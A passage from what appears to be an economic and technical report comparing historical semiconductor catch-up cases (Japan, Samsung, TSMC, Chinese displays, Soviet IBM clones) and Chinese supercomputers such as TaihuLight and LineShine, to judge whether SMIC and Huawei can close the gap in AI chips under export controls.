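Memory chips are standard products, so these results may not apply to the logic chips that TSMC and SMIC make for other companies. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of contract manufacturing, using 17,089 responses to an industry survey in which chip designers reported what they paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019.

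Their estimate of the learning rate depends heavily on what counts as experience:

| Experience counted | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's own output on the same process | 4.5% |
| Also its output on other processes | 12.4% |
| Also other countries' output on the same process | 22.3% |

Goldberg and colleagues prefer the last estimate. In it, a wafer made in another country adds about a seventh as much experience as one the manufacturer makes itself, compared with a third in Irwin and Klenow's study. A wafer the manufacturer makes on a different process adds about a sixth as much. This carry-over between processes suggests that making 14 nm chips helped SMIC learn to make 7 nm ones.

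The evidence for learning across borders is largely the prices followers charged when they entered a market. When China began making 90 nm chips, for example, it charged much less than Taiwan and Japan had at first, and its prices then fell more slowly. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China had already learned from the leaders. Subsidies could also explain low prices at entry, and the researchers can't rule this out, but prices in other follower countries showed the same pattern. Another weakness is that the study treats each country as a single manufacturer, because the survey recorded the country where a wafer was made but not the company.

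### When experience protects the leader

Learning protects a leader when followers can't learn from the leader's experience. The table shows a follower's unit cost as a multiple of the leader's, assuming they are the only two producers. The first column of results assumes a 20 percent learning rate and no learning from each other. The other two use the studies' estimates but leave out experience with other products.

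| Follower's cumulative output, as a share of the leader's | No learning from the leader | Irwin and Klenow | Goldberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4× | 1.5× | 2.0× |
| 10% | 2.1× | 1.4× | 1.7× |
| 50% | 1.25× | 1.1× | 1.2× |

A newcomer that learns nothing from the leader has costs more than four times the leader's, which would ruin most companies. If it learns as much as these studies suggest, its costs are only 1.5 to 2 times the leader's, and a government could subsidise it until it caught up.

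Export controls push SMIC towards the first column. Goldberg and colleagues think knowledge spreads through customers and equipment suppliers that work with several manufacturers. If ASML and TSMC solve a problem together, for instance, ASML's other customers may benefit. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it can't benefit in this way from improvements to them.

A leader can also use its prices to stay ahead. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese wafers would have cost about 9 percent more if manufacturers had ignored the value of future experience. By charging less, TSMC wins more orders and learns faster, while its competitors get fewer chances to learn.

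A follower's costs get closer to the leader's over time if both companies stay on the same process. Suppose a leader has made 1,000 batches and makes another 100 a year, while a follower starts from zero and also makes 100 a year. With a 20 percent learning rate, and if the follower learns nothing from the leader, its costs are 2.2 times the leader's after one year, 1.6 times after three and 1.25 times after ten. SMIC has been making 7 nm chips since 2022 and may well approach TSMC's costs for those chips. But TSMC has moved on to better processes, so cheaper 7 nm chips would not by themselves close the performance gap.

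### Japan overtakes the United States in memory

In the 1970s, Japanese companies stayed one generation behind American companies in memory chips. Just as they were catching up on the 1K chip, the Americans introduced the 4K chip, and the same thing happened with the 16K. Shin (2015) argues in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* that Japan caught up by working on two generations at once. Its companies developed the 64K chip while they were still catching up on the 16K, and finished it in 1979, at almost the same time as the Americans.

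Japanese companies then won the market through better manufacturing. In 1980 the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers. The best American supplier's chips had six times as many errors as the worst Japanese supplier's, and the Japanese chips were cheaper. Most American companies, including Intel, eventually stopped making DRAM.

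Historians disagree about how much the Japanese government's best-known programme helped the country catch up. The Very Large-Scale Integration (VLSI) Project of 1976–80 brought the government and competing companies together to develop advanced chips. It produced more than 1,000 patents. But only 15 to 20 percent of its budget went to joint laboratories, and some researchers think the cooperation achieved little beyond better electron-beam equipment. Shin believes the project mainly helped by directing companies towards the next generation of chips and the processes for making them.

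Steady investment probably mattered more. Between 1973 and 1978, Japanese chipmakers spent 17.8 percent of their sales on factories and equipment, compared with 12 percent for American ones. Japan's chipmakers belonged to large electronics groups, which could support them with profits from other products when chip prices fell. Most American producers sold only chips and had to cut back in a recession. Japanese firms also took more risks with new equipment. In the late 1970s they moved more quickly from 3-inch to 5-inch wafers, which have 2.8 times the area.

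Japan also had help from abroad. In 1976 it still imported 70 to 80 percent of its chipmaking equipment, although its own toolmakers reduced this share to about half by 1980. American companies had licensed their technology to Japanese companies since the 1950s. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the Japanese government decided which companies received licences and forced changes in Japan's favour in 40 percent of the agreements it reviewed.

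Japan's lead in memory chips did not last. Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government had to encourage its companies to produce less. Irwin and Klenow calculate that this had about the same effect on the market as a 25 percent rise in Japanese companies' costs for 64K and 256K chips. The agreement did not bind Korean companies, which gave them a chance to expand.

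Japan's remaining memory makers gradually merged. NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses in 2000 to form Elpida, which took over Mitsubishi's memory business in 2003. Semiconductor Digest's *Architecture innovation in the DRAM industry* describes how Elpida cut production while its competitors flooded the market. Elpida lost its economies of scale and ran up heavy losses, and the American company Micron bought it in 2013.

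### Samsung's seven years

Samsung started even further behind. It sold its first 64K chip in 1984, five years after the Americans and Japanese had developed theirs. By 1991 it had become the first company to mass-produce the 16M chip, according to Shin. It became the largest DRAM maker in 1992 and the largest memory maker overall in 1993. South Korea passed Japan in 1999.

Samsung used much the same strategy as the Japanese. It developed the 4M and 16M chips at almost the same time and took two years to get the 16M from development to mass production, while its established competitors took three.

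Samsung also invested when others did not. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* finds that the lead in DRAM tended to change hands during downturns. In the 1970s, Japanese companies expanded while American ones cut back, and Samsung overtook the Japanese during the downturn of the late 1980s and early 1990s. New factories take years to build, so a company that invests when prices are low has more to sell when they recover. The strategy is very risky, since the company can run out of money before prices recover.

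Samsung caught up before Korean suppliers did. In 1989 South Korea still imported 97 percent of its chipmaking equipment and 90 percent of its materials. It had almost no computer industry to buy the chips it made, and exported about 90 percent of them. Memory chips suited this approach because customers could easily switch to a new supplier whose chips met the same standard.

The Korean government paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s, but foreign companies supplied much of the knowledge. Goldberg and colleagues cite a count of 22 technology agreements between the three main Korean chipmakers and foreign partners from 1983 to 1985. Most of the partners were American. Japanese companies shared much less because they expected the Koreans to become competitors.

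When Shin wrote in 2015, no other country had taken the lead in memory chips from South Korea. Samsung's rise is therefore evidence that a company can catch up from five years behind, but not that every well-funded follower will.

### TSMC overtakes Intel

Taiwan had no large electronics groups like Japan's and Korea's, so its government took most of the early risk. In the 1970s a state laboratory built a pilot factory with technology from the American company RCA. The laboratory later passed its knowledge on to private companies, including its spin-offs United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) and TSMC.

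TSMC opened in 1987 as a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by others. It didn't compete with its customers, and companies without factories could share the cost of its equipment. Their combined orders also gave TSMC more experience than any single designer's orders could have. In Goldberg and colleagues' survey, Taiwanese factories made 56 percent of the wafers that designers bought from foundries, compared with 7 percent for American factories.

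For most of this time Intel had better transistors. It lost its lead on a process it called 10 nm, which Wong and Plummer's *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* treats as roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7 nm. Intel had planned to introduce it in about 2016 but did not reach high-volume production until 2019, a year after TSMC. By 2023 Intel was three years behind.

Intel's mistake was partly technical, since it relied on DUV multi-patterning and could not get good enough yields. Its 10 nm process is a better example of how long learning can take when a company sets itself too hard a problem than of successful learning by doing, which is how Goldberg and colleagues present it. SMIC faces a similar problem with N+4, although it can study processes that others have already made to work.

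Intel's experience also weakens the argument that leaders can stay ahead simply by spending. Culpan, in *Moore’s Law Keeps Chip Leaders Ahead of the Pack*, argues that followers rarely gain ground because the leaders keep moving too. He notes that TSMC spent $4.5 billion on research and development in a single year, seven times as much as SMIC. But Intel spent $15.2 billion that year and was still behind TSMC. (Intel's figure includes the cost of designing its own chips.)

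TSMC's success is a limited guide to SMIC's chances. TSMC could buy the same machines as Intel, including EUV, and sell to the world's best chip designers. It overtook Intel after Intel made a mistake, and it did not have to work around missing equipment as SMIC does.

### China and flat-panel displays

China has already caught up in making liquid-crystal displays (LCDs), a process that resembles chip making. LCD factories print transistors on large sheets of glass, using lithography machines much like those for chips. The features are far larger, so the machines are easier to make and to obtain.

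Japanese companies led the flat-panel display industry in the early 1990s, and Korean companies then followed the same path they had taken in memory chips. By 1998 Samsung was the world's second-largest producer of flat-panel computer displays, according to *Institutions and knowledge* (2018).

The Chinese company BOE entered LCD manufacturing by buying a Korean display business in 2003, which gave it patents, engineers and a working factory. It opened its own large plant in Beijing in 2005 and lost money for years. Local governments helped pay for more plants, including some built when panel prices were low. In late 2017 BOE opened the first factory to use glass sheets about three metres across, which let it cut more large television screens from each sheet. China overtook South Korea in LCD production at about that time, and Samsung stopped making LCD panels in 2022.

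BOE had several advantages that SMIC lacks. It could buy the best Japanese machines, and television makers, many of them already in China, could easily switch to its panels. Korean companies also chose to leave much of the LCD market and concentrate on newer OLED displays. China's success with LCDs shows that its governments will support a company through long losses, but not what a company can do without the leading equipment.

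### Projects that failed

Catching up is harder than it may look from the successful countries alone. China began trying to build a chip industry in the 1960s, and its early state projects shared most features of the Korean and Taiwanese ones, including public money, imported technology and foreign partners.

China's government launched Project 908 in 1990 to build a modern chip factory in Wuxi. Approvals, negotiations and construction delayed production until late in the decade, when the factory's process was already out of date. Project 909 moved faster, and its Shanghai factory, a joint venture with Japan's NEC, began making memory chips in 1999. Memory prices collapsed in 2001, and the company later turned to contract manufacturing. It is now part of the chipmaker Hua Hong, and SMIC is now licensing its 7 nm processes to Hua Hong.

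Tsinghua Unigroup made another attempt at DRAM. Caixin Global reported in 2020 that Unigroup had hired Yukio Sakamoto, the Japanese executive who thought slower progress would favour latecomers, to set up the business. Unigroup defaulted on its debts that November and later abandoned the plan.

Goldberg and colleagues favour an explanation by the political scientist John Minnich, who argues that China had too little bargaining power. Until the 2010s, it used many of its imported chips in goods for export, so foreign chipmakers had little reason to trade their technology for access to Chinese customers. China's domestic market has since grown, and its industrial policy has had better results since 2014, when the government set up a national chip investment fund.

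A lack of subsidies is not a convincing explanation. South Korea announced somewhat more support for its chip industry than China did between 2010 and 2022, relative to the size of their economies. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that unexplained advantages, which they interpret as subsidies, made production costs about 6 to 7 percent lower in China, Japan and South Korea than in Taiwan. If they are right, Taiwan had the best foundry despite having the smallest production subsidies of the four.

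GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker owned by an Abu Dhabi investment fund, failed for a different reason. It was one of the few companies developing a 7 nm process and had access to EUV machines, but in August 2018 it stopped the work and turned to older and more specialised processes. AMD, its main customer for advanced chips, moved its 7 nm orders to TSMC.

The decision was mainly financial. A new chip factory now costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). A company with few customers has to spread that cost over fewer wafers, and it also learns more slowly. UMC made a similar choice, as Wong and Plummer note. Both companies could have bought the machines SMIC wants but did not expect enough sales to justify them.

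SMIC is less exposed to this problem because its customers have few alternatives and the Chinese government may accept losses that private investors would not. Access to equipment was not enough for GlobalFoundries, but a company may still need it to succeed.

### Why a leader might be overtaken

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) offers a theory of why a leader sometimes doesn't keep pulling ahead, as it should if experience lowers costs.

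The model has two countries, Britain and the United States, and two kinds of goods, food and manufactures. Britain starts with more experience in manufacturing, so it makes all the manufactured goods and pays higher wages. If consumers spend a share *m* of their income on manufactures, and *m* is more than half, British wages are *m*/(1 − *m*) times American wages.

Then someone invents a better way to manufacture. At first it is less productive than the old method is in experienced British hands, so British companies ignore it. American companies have no experience to lose, and their wages are lower. They adopt the new method if

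*A*₂(0) / *A*₁(*K*) > (1 − *m*) / *m*

*A*₂(0) is the new method's productivity before anyone has experience with it, and *A*₁(*K*) is the old method's productivity given Britain's experience, *K*. With *m* = 0.6, British wages are 1.5 times as high as American ones, so the new method is worth using in America if it is at least two-thirds as productive as the old one is in Britain. American companies then gain experience with it and eventually overtake the British.

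Four conditions must hold. The leader must have much higher wages, the new technology must look worse to experienced producers, experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one, and the new technology must eventually be much better.

The theory fits the chip industry only loosely. It assumes that learning stays inside a country, but Irwin and Klenow found that knowledge spread between countries as easily as within them. Wages also make up a smaller share of costs in a chip factory than in the cotton mills in the theory's historical examples.

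Export controls make the comparison somewhat better. They keep more knowledge inside each country, and they give Chinese companies a different reason to adopt a technology that looks worse, since they can't buy the better one. Huawei's LogicFolding is the obvious candidate for such a technology. But the third condition probably fails, because TSMC's experience with transistors and packaging is very useful for stacking chips. Its customers are already stacking them, so TSMC is not ignoring the new technology as the British did.

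Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, take a broader view, drawing on six industries that range from steel to wine. They argue that followers overtake leaders when a "window of opportunity" opens and the follower responds better than the leader. They describe three kinds:

- A technological window opens when a new technology makes old experience less valuable, as when consumer electronics changed from analog to digital.
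- A demand window opens when a new group of customers appears or a downturn makes it cheaper to enter.
- An institutional window opens when a government changes the rules or supports an industry.

The leader may fail to respond because it is satisfied with its current products. It may also lose its position without making an obvious mistake.

Huawei seems to have at least two of these windows. Demand for AI chips is growing faster than supply, and American and Chinese policies have kept Nvidia's best products out of the Chinese market. These windows do not guarantee success. Lee and Malerba also describe aborted catch-up, in which a follower gains ground and then stalls, and give Ireland's software industry as an example.

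This theory is weak as a forecast because windows of opportunity are much easier to identify afterwards. Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017) simulated it and could produce an aborted catch-up, a lasting lead or the return of an old leader. The result depended on how disruptive the new technology was, how committed companies were to the old one, and how capable the leader was at the start. The theory is therefore useful as a list of things to look for, but it can't predict whether Huawei will catch up.

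### The conditions today

Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. This is the strongest historical evidence against a quick Chinese catch-up at the leading edge. SMIC has also used foreign technology. It imported DUV machines and has gone about as far with them as TSMC did before adopting EUV. The next step is to replace the leader's most important machine while also learning to make the chips, and no follower in these cases had to do that.

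China's chances look better in memory than in logic. HBM follows industry standards, so buyers can switch to a new supplier more easily. Wong and Plummer think standardisation helps explain why Chinese companies had progressed faster in memory. At a learning rate of 20 percent, CXMT would need about 25 times as much cumulative output to raise its HBM3E yield from 25 to 70 percent, if all the cost savings came from higher yields. CXMT has only just started production, so it could reach that output within a few years if it can get the equipment to expand.

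The table compares the conditions behind earlier successes with the positions of SMIC and Huawei. SMIC's main competitor is TSMC, and Huawei's is Nvidia.

| Condition | Where it helped before | SMIC | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the best equipment | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Chinese displays | No. It has DUV machines but no EUV | No. It depends on SMIC and on its own new factories |
| Export markets | South Korea and Taiwan | Mainly for older chips | Few so far, but it has a large and partly protected home market |
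| A standard product | Memory and displays | No. Designers have to adapt each chip to its process | No. Customers have to adapt their software to CANN |
| Investment in downturns | Japan, Samsung, Chinese displays | Likely, given state support | Likely, but no slump in AI chip sales has tested it |
| A leader's error | TSMC against Intel | None visible at TSMC | None visible at Nvidia, though export policy limits its sales in China |

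## Earlier attempts to compute with weaker chips

The Soviet Union and China's state supercomputing centres both tried to build powerful computers after foreign governments restricted their access to the best chips. The Soviet industry stayed years behind IBM. China built machines with its own processors that reached first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, in 2016 and again in 2026. Both machines were much better at some kinds of work than others.

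### The Soviet decision to copy IBM

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited computer sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions* describes how dummy companies, set up with Western businesspeople, evaded these controls by buying computers legally and smuggling them into the Soviet Union. Some computers were also sold openly, including two American Univacs that the airline Aeroflot bought in 1975 for about $5 million each, according to Time magazine.

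Soviet engineers had their own designs, the best known of which was the BESM-6, a supercomputer from 1965. But in 1966 planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. *RYAD*, an essay on the copies, explains that this gave the Soviet bloc a proven design and a large library of Western software. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) adds that IBM had documented its standards well, which made the machines easier to clone.

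The copies, known as the Ryad or ES series, made up almost all Soviet and East European work on general-purpose computers, according to the CIA. The agency found that Western technology guided the choice of components as well as the overall design.

Estimates of the lag depend on which machines one compares. In an article published after 1975, *Time* reported that the most advanced computers in general Soviet use were close copies of a series IBM had introduced in 1964, which implies a lag of at least 11 years. It said Soviet computers lagged most in speed. According to *The Rise and Fall of the Soviet Computer Industry*, factories were still making the BESM-6 in 1987, when the design was 22 years old. Using the age of a design still in production exaggerates the lag, but no leading Western company was selling a 22-year-old design as a supercomputer.

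Copying IBM's computers made it hard for the Soviet bloc to catch up. Soviet engineers could start only after IBM had shown its design, and their components were years behind IBM's. If each copy takes eight years, the copier stays eight years behind, however good the copies are. When IBM moved on to the System/370, the Soviet bloc had to copy that too.

### Export controls or the Soviet economy

*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) argues that changes in Western export controls during the 1960s led to changes in Soviet technology policy. Goodman, a computing specialist at the University of Virginia, found that a massive transfer of foreign technology later made the Soviet industry less isolated. The industry made much of its progress in the same period, which suggests that better access to foreign technology helped.

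An article in T-invariant traces the lag to the 1950s, when the industry began. This is weak evidence against the importance of export controls, because CoCom was already operating by then.

Weak civilian demand is a better argument for domestic causes. According to Time, the Soviet State Bank was the largest banking operation in the world but had no modern computer system for processing cheques. Shops did not use computers to track stock, and Aeroflot had not computerised its domestic bookings. Western computer makers earned much of their money from banks, shops and airlines. Export controls did not stop the State Bank from using Soviet computers.

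Low demand also meant low production. The Soviet Union built 355 BESM-6s in about 20 years, or about 18 a year. It and its allies built more than 15,000 ES machines in 30 years, or about 500 a year. Chip factories improve their yields and lower their costs as they produce more, so orders this small leave them with poor yields and high costs.

Copying IBM was not a hopeless strategy, since Western companies such as Amdahl also sold machines compatible with the System/360. Those companies had good components and customers who wanted cheaper computers. The Soviet industry had neither, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison how much each mattered. The domestic causes were probably more important, because smuggling and legal imports could supply components but not customers. The Soviet Union never really tested whether quantity could make up for weaker computers, because it did not build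 many.

### The 2015 embargo and TaihuLight

China's supercomputers relied on American chips until the mid-2010s. Tianhe-2, which led the TOP500 from 2013 to 2015, used Intel processors together with Intel's Xeon Phi, a chip with many small cores. In February 2015 the US government put the university that built it and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) gave suspected use in nuclear weapons work as the reason. It allowed case-by-case licences, but in practice the centres could no longer get the Xeon Phi.

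The embargo probably delayed China's next record. *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman, 2016) reports that an upgrade with newer Xeon Phis would probably have taken Tianhe-2 to around 100 petaFLOP/s well before China reached that level with its own chips.

Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place in June 2016, used a Chinese processor called the SW26010. American sanctions don't explain TaihuLight, although Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) calls them "a catalyst for innovation". Feldman notes that the machine's designers had planned to use the SW26010 before the embargo. An earlier chip in the same family had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011, and the SW26010 was about 22 times as fast. The embargo may still have increased support for later Chinese chips.

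The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* reports that SMIC made the SW26010 on a 28 nm process when TSMC was already producing 16 nm chips. The table compares TaihuLight with Tianhe-2 and the two fastest American machines, using data from Fu, Liao and colleagues (2016), *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer*, and Dongarra, Heroux and Luszczek (2016), *HPCG Update*. LINPACK and HPCG are speed tests.

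| | TaihuLight | Tianhe-2 | Titan (US) | Sequoia (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main processors | Chinese | Intel | AMD and Nvidia | IBM |
| Cores | 10.6 million | 3.1 million | 0.56 million | 1.6 million |
| Peak speed (petaFLOP/s) | 125 | 55 | 27 | 20 |
| LINPACK (petaFLOP/s) | 93.0 | 33.9 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| Power | 15.4 MW | 17.8 MW | about 8 MW | about 8 MW |
| LINPACK gigaFLOP/s per watt | 6.0 | 1.9 | about 2 | about 2 |
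| HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| HPCG as a share of peak | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

On LINPACK, TaihuLight was more than five times as fast as Titan and about three times as efficient. But Titan and Sequoia dated from 2012, and Titan's Nvidia chips were also made on a 28 nm process. TaihuLight's process was therefore older than the best available in 2016 but no older than its main American rival's.

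TaihuLight's designers also saved power by giving it little memory. Japan's K computer, with only about a ninth of TaihuLight's LINPACK speed, had slightly more memory. Feldman points out that a more reasonable amount of memory would have made TaihuLight considerably less efficient.

### Why the two tests disagree

LINPACK solves *n* equations with *n* unknowns. The equations fill a table of *n*² numbers, and solving them takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, so

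operations per number = (2/3)*n*³ / *n*² = 2*n*/3

When *n* is in the millions, the computer uses each number millions of times. It can copy a block of numbers into fast memory next to the arithmetic units and work on it for a long time before it needs another, so slow main memory hardly matters.

HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients) also solves equations, but each equation involves at most 27 of the unknowns. Simulations of air flow or heat produce equations like this, because each point in space directly affects only its neighbours. In each pass through the data, the computer uses each number for only one multiplication and one addition. Each number takes up 8 bytes, so the test performs at most a quarter of an operation per byte.

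The TaihuLight supercomputer could read 5.6 petabytes a second from all its memory. A calculation that does one operation for every four bytes read could therefore run at no more than 1.4 petaFLOP/s, or 1.1 percent of the computer's peak speed. TaihuLight reached about a quarter of this limit, partly because it also had to read where each number belongs in the equations. *Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer makes its appearance* (Dongarra, 2016) attributes the low speed to a modest network as well as slow memory.

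Lockwood (2016), in *An uninformed perspective on TaihuLight's design*, suspected that TaihuLight's builders had designed it to win the ranking rather than to do science. He calculated that the processor could do over 350 operations in the time it took to load two numbers. Dongarra also criticised parts of the design but concluded that the computer was "not just a stunt machine". Three programs written for it reached the final of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for large scientific computations. Two ran at 30 to 40 petaFLOP/s, which is between a quarter and a third of the computer's peak speed and about 100 times its HPCG score.

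Programs needed a lot of work to run that well. Each of TaihuLight's small cores had 64 kilobytes of fast memory, and programmers usually had to decide for themselves what to keep there. Fu and colleagues adapted a widely used atmospheric model, part of a climate software package with millions of lines of code written for ordinary processors. *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024) describes an eight-year effort to develop a climate model for Sunway machines.

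### OceanLight, an exascale machine at 14 nm

The United States extended its controls to more of China's supercomputing industry. The rule *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covered the computer maker Sugon and a military institute in Wuxi, which it named among the leaders of China's exascale programme. An exascale computer performs at least 1 exaFLOP/s, or 1,000 petaFLOP/s. In 2021 the United States also listed the Wuxi centre that houses TaihuLight, the supercomputing centre in Shenzhen and several chip designers (Federal Register, 2021).

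By then China already had an exascale computer, TaihuLight's successor OceanLight. It used a 14 nm processor from SMIC, and The Next Platform reports that it was running at least a year before the United States had a comparable machine. Its largest known configuration had 107,520 processors and a peak speed of 1.51 exaFLOP/s, 12 times TaihuLight's. The Next Platform's figures, which include an estimated clock speed, allow a rough breakdown of the gain.

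| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More cores per processor | 1.5× |
| More calculations per core in each clock cycle | 2× |
| Higher clock speed | 1.5× |
| More processors | 2.6× |
| Total | 12× |

Memory bandwidth did not keep up with processing speed. Each processor could do 14 teraFLOP/s but read only 307 gigabytes a second, so it had to do about 46 operations per byte read to stay busy, twice as many as TaihuLight's. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), which used the full configuration to simulate a quantum computer, calls the machine's memory relatively modest. *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery Flows* (2023), which simulated air flow in engines, reports that memory bandwidth could still limit the simulations, even with a method that reduces data traffic.

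China did not enter OceanLight in the TOP500, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from scientific papers. One of them, *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (August 2025), describes a slightly smaller system, with 102,400 processors and a combined peak of about 1.4 exaFLOP/s. It also reports tests on a 256-node pilot for a new computer later known as LineShine.

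### LineShine

According to TOP500 (2026), LineShine, a computer in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026 and kept it in November, by which time no other large Chinese system had joined the list. It has 45,360 LX2 processors and no GPUs. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) compares it with El Capitan, the American computer it replaced at the top of the list. The mixed-precision test is closer to AI workloads than LINPACK is, because it solves the same kind of problem but does most of the calculation in shorter number formats.

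| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| LINPACK (exaFLOP/s) | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | 22.0 | 17.4 |
| Mixed-precision test (exaFLOP/s) | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| LINPACK gigaFLOP/s per watt | 52 | 61 |

Unlike TaihuLight, LineShine also leads on HPCG, mainly because of its HBM. It reaches 0.8 percent of its peak speed on that test. An LX2 can read about 4 terabytes a second from its HBM and needs only 15 operations per byte to be fully used, compared with 22 for TaihuLight's processor and 46 for OceanLight's.

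Some real programs still run at a small fraction of LineShine's peak speed. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion brain cells that ran at 24 petaFLOP/s on 18,432 of the system's nodes, about 1 percent of their peak.

El Capitan is only 17 percent more efficient than LineShine on LINPACK, which is impressive if LineShine's chips come from an older process. Dongarra reports that LineShine's builders have not disclosed the process or the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* infers by elimination that SMIC made the chips on a 7 nm-class process, and Harold, in *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs*, attributes the design to Huawei. LineShine's LX2 chip has 304 cores running at 1.55 GHz. Using many slow cores allows a lower voltage, which saves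 power but requires more silicon.

LineShine does not show that China can make HBM in quantity, because the system's memory could have come from abroad. Xinhua calls the system fully domestic, but Dongarra's report does not name the memory supplier. Its processors need about 1.5 million gigabytes of HBM in total, less than 1 percent of the foreign memory that Epoch AI thinks Huawei stockpiled.

China has at least one other new exascale machine. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) used both LineShine and a system called CNIS, which has 5,632 nodes with eight GPU-like accelerators each. CNIS is not among the TOP500's leading systems, so the ranking is an incomplete record of what China has built.

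### Why AI needs more than a few large machines

China's supercomputers show that a government can make up for weaker chips by using more of them if it needs only a few machines. TaihuLight used 40,960 processors and LineShine 45,360, while Huawei plans to ship about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 alone. If LineShine's dies are the size of the Ascend 950's and SMIC's yield is only 5 percent, SMIC would need about 10,000 wafers for the whole computer, or two weeks' production at the lowest estimate of its capacity. The same yield would be a serious problem for Huawei, which would need about 24,000 wafers every month.

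Even LineShine, the fastest computer in the TOP500, is small by the standards of AI. Dongarra puts its peak FP16 speed at 11 exaFLOP/s, about the same as 11,000 H100s. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in early 2025. Most AI companies don't enter their systems in the TOP500. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the largest cloud companies entered theirs (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

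AI also differs from most scientific computing in how it uses memory. Training a model and processing a long prompt resemble LINPACK, so a machine with strong arithmetic and weak memory can do both well if it supports short number formats. Generating an answer for one user is closer to HPCG and would leave almost all the arithmetic units idle in a design like TaihuLight's. Huawei therefore cannot neglect memory as TaihuLight's designers did.

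Commercial pressure makes weaker chips harder to accept. A state research programme supported TaihuLight, which cost about 1.8 billion yuan ($280 million), including its building and software, according to Dongarra's slides *With Extreme Scale Computing the Rules Have Changed*. Its owners did not have to sell computing more cheaply than an American rival, and they could wait years for scientists to adapt their programs. An AI company that pays several times as much for computing has to charge more, offer less or find someone to cover its losses. It also has to support new models within months.

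The same pressure brings Huawei large orders from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. These orders pay for longer production runs and give many engineers a reason to fix faults in Huawei's software. The Soviet computer industry lacked such demand, and a factory making 18 supercomputers a year had far fewer customers to learn from.

The supercomputer record is more encouraging for a single state-backed AI project. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, with 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, would have about seven times LineShine's peak speed at FP16. China could plausibly build a few such sites by giving them priority over other customers, but each would use chips that the rest of its AI industry also needs.
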